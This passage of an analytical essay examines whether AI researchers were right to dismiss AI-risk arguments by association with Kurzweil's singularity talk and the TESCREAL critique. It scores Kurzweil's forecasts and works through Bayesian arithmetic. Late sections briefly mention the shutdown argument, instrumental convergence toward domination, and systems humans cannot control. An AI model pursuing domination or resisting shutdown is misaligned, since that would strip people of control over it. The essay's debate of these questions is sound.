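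In the summer of 2026, many researchers took AI risk seriously even though prominent people were again talking about the singularity. This rules out only the strongest form of the label explanation, that researchers cannot take the risk seriously while such talk is going on. A weaker form is still possible, because the letter left the word out and 69 of the 70 commenters did not use it. The drafters and commenters may have found the word embarrassing, or "automated AI research" may have better described what worried them.

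In the second comparison, both the word and the speaker changed. In 2010 a researcher would have heard about the singularity from the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit with no AI products, and in 2026 from the people who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Economists accepted a paper under Vernon Smith's name far more readily than the same paper under an unknown name, and AI researchers may likewise accept the word from Hassabis even though they would have held it against the Singularity Institute.

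## Whether dismissal by association was reasonable

Some researchers probably stopped reading when they saw the word "singularity", and they may have been right to. Anyone who works on AI hears far more sweeping claims about minds and machines than they could check, and most of the claims are wrong. A busy researcher therefore has to choose which claims to examine by surface features, including an author's vocabulary and associates.

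### The arithmetic of a shortcut

Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that 1 in 50 unusual claims deserves serious study, and that a certain cue, such as a futurist word in the title, appears on 5% of those claims and on 40% of the rest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds that a claim deserves study by the ratio of those two percentages:

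odds after seeing the cue = (1/49) × (5/40) = 1/392

An endorsement by a respected expert, by contrast, raises the odds that a claim deserves study. If experts are ten times more likely to endorse a claim that deserves study than one that doesn't, the odds rise to 10/392, or about 1 to 39. The table applies this to 10,000 claims, assuming that experts endorse half of the deserving ones and 5% of the others.

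| | Deserve study | Do not | Chance that a claim deserves study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 200 | 9,800 | 1 in 50 |
| Claims with the cue | 10 | 3,920 | about 1 in 390 |
| Claims with the cue and an endorsement | 5 | 196 | about 1 in 40 |

A reader who skips every claim with the cue misses 10 of the 200 good ones and avoids 3,920 bad ones. Of the remaining claims, 1 in 32 deserves study. Skipping is worthwhile even for a reader with no prejudice against futurists, provided the cue is more common on bad claims than on good ones. Stuart Russell's support could also matter so much without any snobbery, because in this example one endorsement more than cancels the cue.

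Nobody has measured how often work associated with the singularity was poor, but researchers had some grounds for treating the association as a sign of poor work. A lot of writing about the singularity promised immortality by a date that suited the writer, and LeCun and Jordan both complained that the people writing it had contributed nothing a working scientist could use.

The arithmetic only justifies leaving a paper unread, though. A researcher who skips it has learned very little about its argument and ought to say "I haven't looked" if asked. The researcher who answered the institute's summary with a critique of Kurzweil's curves went further and judged the argument.

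### Where the shortcut fails

That researcher also seems to have taken the word as evidence about the wrong claim. Someone who has mostly met "singularity" in connection with exponential curves has learned only how often claims about those curves are bad. The Singularity Institute took its name in 2000, five years before Kurzweil's bestseller, and would have put it on a good argument or a bad one. If the word is equally likely to appear on both, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 1 in 50.

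The truth was probably somewhere in between, because the institute also chose to put Kurzweil on its stage every year, and people's choice of associates is evidence about their judgement. If the cue appeared on 20% of good claims and 40% of bad ones, the chance that a claim with the cue was good would fall only to about 1 in 100. A reader could often find out which claim the word belonged to by reading one more paragraph, which is little effort when the answer makes that much difference.

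High stakes also change the calculation. If studying a claim properly takes ten hours and 1 in 390 claims is worthwhile, a reader would spend about 3,900 hours, or roughly two working years, for each worthwhile claim. A new training method is unlikely to justify that much of one person's time, but a sound warning that the field's own success could kill people would justify many times more.

Large stakes are not enough to earn a claim a hearing, because anyone can claim that extinction is at stake and researchers can't examine every such claim. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands a real sacrifice in return for a minute chance of an enormous benefit. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, objects that expected value (the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability) is hard to apply rigorously when there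 is so little information about the probability. Brennan, however, argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people who worry about AI generally expect advanced AI well before 2100 and are not acting on a one-in-a-billion chance, and that philosophers in their circle treat Pascal's mugging as a paradox to escape.

A profession with thousands of members can also spare two working years that one researcher cannot, so it can be sensible for almost everyone to skip a claim as long as somebody reads it. The shortcut fails when everyone waits for someone else's endorsement before reading the claim, because then nobody reads it.

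AI researchers did not quite reach that point, because the AAAI panel did look at the idea of an intelligence explosion. But its interim report gave so few reasons that colleagues could not tell how much of its scepticism came from the argument and how much from the surface cues they had also seen. This affects how much evidence a count of expert opinions provides. If an expert is twice as likely to dismiss a bad claim as a good one, three independent dismissals divide the odds that the claim is good by eight. But if all three experts merely reacted to the word "singularity", a reader who has already allowed for the word should not change the odds at all. Ng invited people to count opinions when he remarked that thoughtful researchers such as LeCun and Bengio had criticised the fears.

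AI researchers had faced a similar case in 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic from the opposite side, argued that AI was heading for trouble. He had no standing in computing, so on the surface researchers had good reason to ignore him. He was right about several of the difficulties, including how badly programs would cope with ambiguous language, but quite wrong to suggest that digital computers were close to their limit. Reading him and sorting the good points from the bad would have worked better than either trusting or dismissing him, but dismissal by association is a shortcut meant to avoid that work.

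### How good were Kurzweil's forecasts?

Dismissal by association with Kurzweil also assumes that he was an unreliable source. This assumption is unusually easy to test because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed his own predictions for 2009. He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together give his often-quoted success rate of 86%. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he thought fair because he had made the forecasts by decade.

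Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, was dissatisfied with the scores he found online, so he recruited nine volunteers for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). They rated 172 statements Kurzweil had made about 2009 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the predictions separately and much more harshly. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. The strictest rater was the programmer Dan Luu, who took a list of Kurzweil's forecasts from Wikipedia for *Futurist predictions* (2022) and read each one literally.

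| Scorer | Forecasts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 from various years | 7% | 93% |

In the three volunteer rows, "right" includes "weakly true", "wrong" includes "weakly false", and percentages are shares of all ratings. The remaining ratings were undecided. The 12% missing from Kurzweil's figures are predictions he called partly correct.

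Much of the spread in assessments of Kurzweil's predictions comes from how generously people interpret them. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009, and he counted this as true because people clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also defended his forecast of translating telephones because translation apps were popular by December 2009. Luu, assessing a similar forecast for the early 2000s, thought the technology was "basically hopeless in 2010".

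The number of predictions isn't fixed either. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted only 108 predictions in the same book and marked 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. Splitting a passage into separate predictions can raise the score. One of the 2013 volunteers pointed to a sentence about intelligent roads for long-distance travel, followed by one saying that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the safer prediction raised the average to 50%. According to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the 2020 volunteers were explicitly told to rate accuracy alone, so even a prediction as safe as "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true.

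Luu also objected to how Armstrong totalled the ratings, and preferred to average them for each statement. By that method, only 3 of the 105 statements for 2019 are plainly true and 32 are plainly false. But averaging is severe in its own way, because a statement that two-thirds of the volunteers call true and the rest call weakly false is averaged to "weakly true". Luu's other complaint was that volunteers skipped statements as they pleased. This has more force for 2013, when each statement had about three ratings, than for 2020, when 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement and supplied over four-fifths of the ratings.

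None of the scorers had a proper baseline, because nobody had asked other well-informed people in 1999 to make equally detailed forecasts. Armstrong thought that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance for such specific statements, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at grading his own predictions. Luu was more critical. Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, and his most exciting ones failed. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He put the current annual gain at "almost a half a year", when the American figure was about 0.2 years.

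Kurzweil's errors clustered by subject. All five statements that the 2020 volunteers unanimously rejected were about lifelike virtual presence and touch. A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 results noticed that Kurzweil had expected too much of hardware and biology but had done better on software. Carbon nanotube chips had not appeared, while speech recognition and usable machine translation had, though only just in time. AI researchers therefore had good reason to ignore his views on ageing and virtual reality, but less reason to dismiss his views on software.

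Most of this evidence also came too late to guide the people who dismissed Kurzweil. At the time of the first Summits, researchers could not know whether his predictions for 2009 would come true, so they had to judge him by his method. The most careful check was done later by volunteers recruited on Less Wrong, where the institute also recruited. They rated his predictions poorly, though researchers often confused them with him.

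Luu saw a real resemblance between the two groups, however. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds a lot of AI safety work, had published a model for forecasting when AI would transform the world. Luu found that its answer depended mostly on the future price of computing. The model gave a 34% chance of such AI if the price stopped improving and an 88% chance if computing were unlimited and free. Luu thought that, much like Kurzweil's estimates, the assumed improvement came "from thin air" and from someone without deep expertise in chips. This association was reasonable because Luu named the shared method and explained how it could go wrong. The criticism counts against the model's dates, but it would count against Good's feedback loop only if the loop depended on those dates.

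### Three years before 2029

In his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", but his own figures show slower growth than he had forecast. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which is one doubling every 16 months or so over roughly 18 years. In 2001 he had put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to shrink. Even if it had stayed at a year, computing power per dollar would have grown about 262,000-fold, some 23 times the gain he reported.

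Kurzweil's best-known prediction is holding up well. He has said for decades that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. As of December 2026, AI systems do expert work in mathematics and programming, and employees of the leading AI companies warn that AI research may be next. It would be premature to declare him right, because the systems are still unreliable at plenty of ordinary professional work, but his date no longer looks eccentric. The 2047 forecast from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey now looks more likely than his to be wrong by a wide margin.

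Whether Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 comes true will depend on how human-level AI is defined. He chose the Turing test, a much lower bar than replacing every worker. He was right that cheap computing would matter a great deal, but partly lucky in how it did, since today's systems learned mostly from enormous quantities of text rather than through the brain scanning he expected.

A researcher in 2010 who doubted Kurzweil's dates because the curves proved so little was reasoning well on the evidence available. The damaging mistake was to conclude from the weakness of the argument for 2029 that human-level AI was nowhere near. When an argument for a date is bad, the date still has to be judged on the other evidence.

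### From Kurzweil to eugenics

A newer kind of dismissal by association links AI safety to ideas older than Kurzweil's. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper in 2024 on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a close relative of extropianism), rationalism (the movement around Less Wrong), effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the prejudices of eugenics survive in the movement, and that companies use the language of "safety" to escape accountability for systems that harm marginalised people.

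Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, makes a related case in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He treats Kurzweil's singularity, Yudkowsky's fear of AI and billionaires' plans for space colonies as parts of one Silicon Valley faith in endless technological growth.

Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, describes some of the historical links. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early champion of transhumanism, was also a prominent eugenicist. In a 1996 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Nick Bostrom, then a student, used a racial slur and claimed that white people are more intelligent than black people. He apologised in 2023, though Grba considers the apology evasive. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which helped found that field, also discussed "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenic worry that less intelligent people will have more children. Yudkowsky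 announced his plan for the Singularity Institute on the same mailing list, so some of the links to AI risk are fairly close.

This history gives readers good reason to ask who funds research on AI risks and who is missing from it. Grba reports that Open Philanthropy granted about $412 million for this research between 2012 and 2024. If a funder pays many people to look for ways AI could go wrong, and few to look for reasons it might not, readers will see more arguments for danger than the evidence alone would have produced. Grba also describes the scholars of existential risk as mostly white men from wealthy Western countries, and thinks they write about aligning AI with "human" values as if people's interests did not conflict. That is a serious gap, because a machine that obeyed its owner perfectly could still be a disaster for everyone else.

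But the history cannot show that the risk argument is false. Inferring that a belief is false from where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of this fallacy and argues that, by the same reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. A better example comes from machine learning itself. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation and regression, and his follower Karl Pearson developed the correlation coefficient that researchers still use. Their politics are a good reason to re-examine what they concluded about race and class, but not to doubt that the coefficient measures what it is supposed to.

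A reader who accepts a claim on its author's word should care very much about the author's motives, but those motives add little once the reader can check each step of the argument. Readers can mostly check Good's loop and the shutdown argument in this way. An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction rests on somebody's judgement, so readers cannot check it step by step, and the estimator's background and friends remain fair evidence.

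Shared ancestry also can't show that a view is false, because opposing views can have the same ancestry. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces AI's "boosters" and "doomers" to the same bundle of ideologies, although doomers insist that the danger is grave and boosters insist that it isn't. If that ancestry were enough to refute a view, both would be false, which is impossible because one is the denial of the other.

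Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that this misdescribes their argument. Their thesis, as DAIR summarises it, concerns what AI developers want and whom their products hurt, and the history explains attitudes that Gebru and Torres believe still exist. Readers can test this thesis against how companies behave now without committing a fallacy. Gebru and Torres also have an objection that does not depend on history, and Yudkowsky could agree with most of it. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their paper as doubting that anyone can build a safe system when its uses are undefined. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but nobody can list all the uses to test for in a machine that is meant to do everything.

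Grba also objects on substance, seeing no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would come to treat domination as its ultimate purpose. This objection misses the point of instrumental convergence, in which domination is only a *means*. His complaint that Bostrom never properly explained how superintelligence would arise is stronger, at least against Bostrom's 2014 book. Grba does accept as plausible Russell's concern that engineers might irreversibly hand critical tasks to systems they cannot adequately control. In a note, he also separates existential risk studies from AI safety research, which he describes as work on making present systems safe and reliable.

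Brennan defends the people Torres criticises but concedes that the label is useful for outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

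Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. On this view, whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they believe it could cause extinction within 30 years, not on what they think about the distant future. This is a little too simple, because people's values influence which dangers they look into and how much proof they ask for. But it does identify the disagreement that evidence could settle. It also fits Torres's odd position. By Brennan's account, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is very close to what Yudkowsky is asking for.
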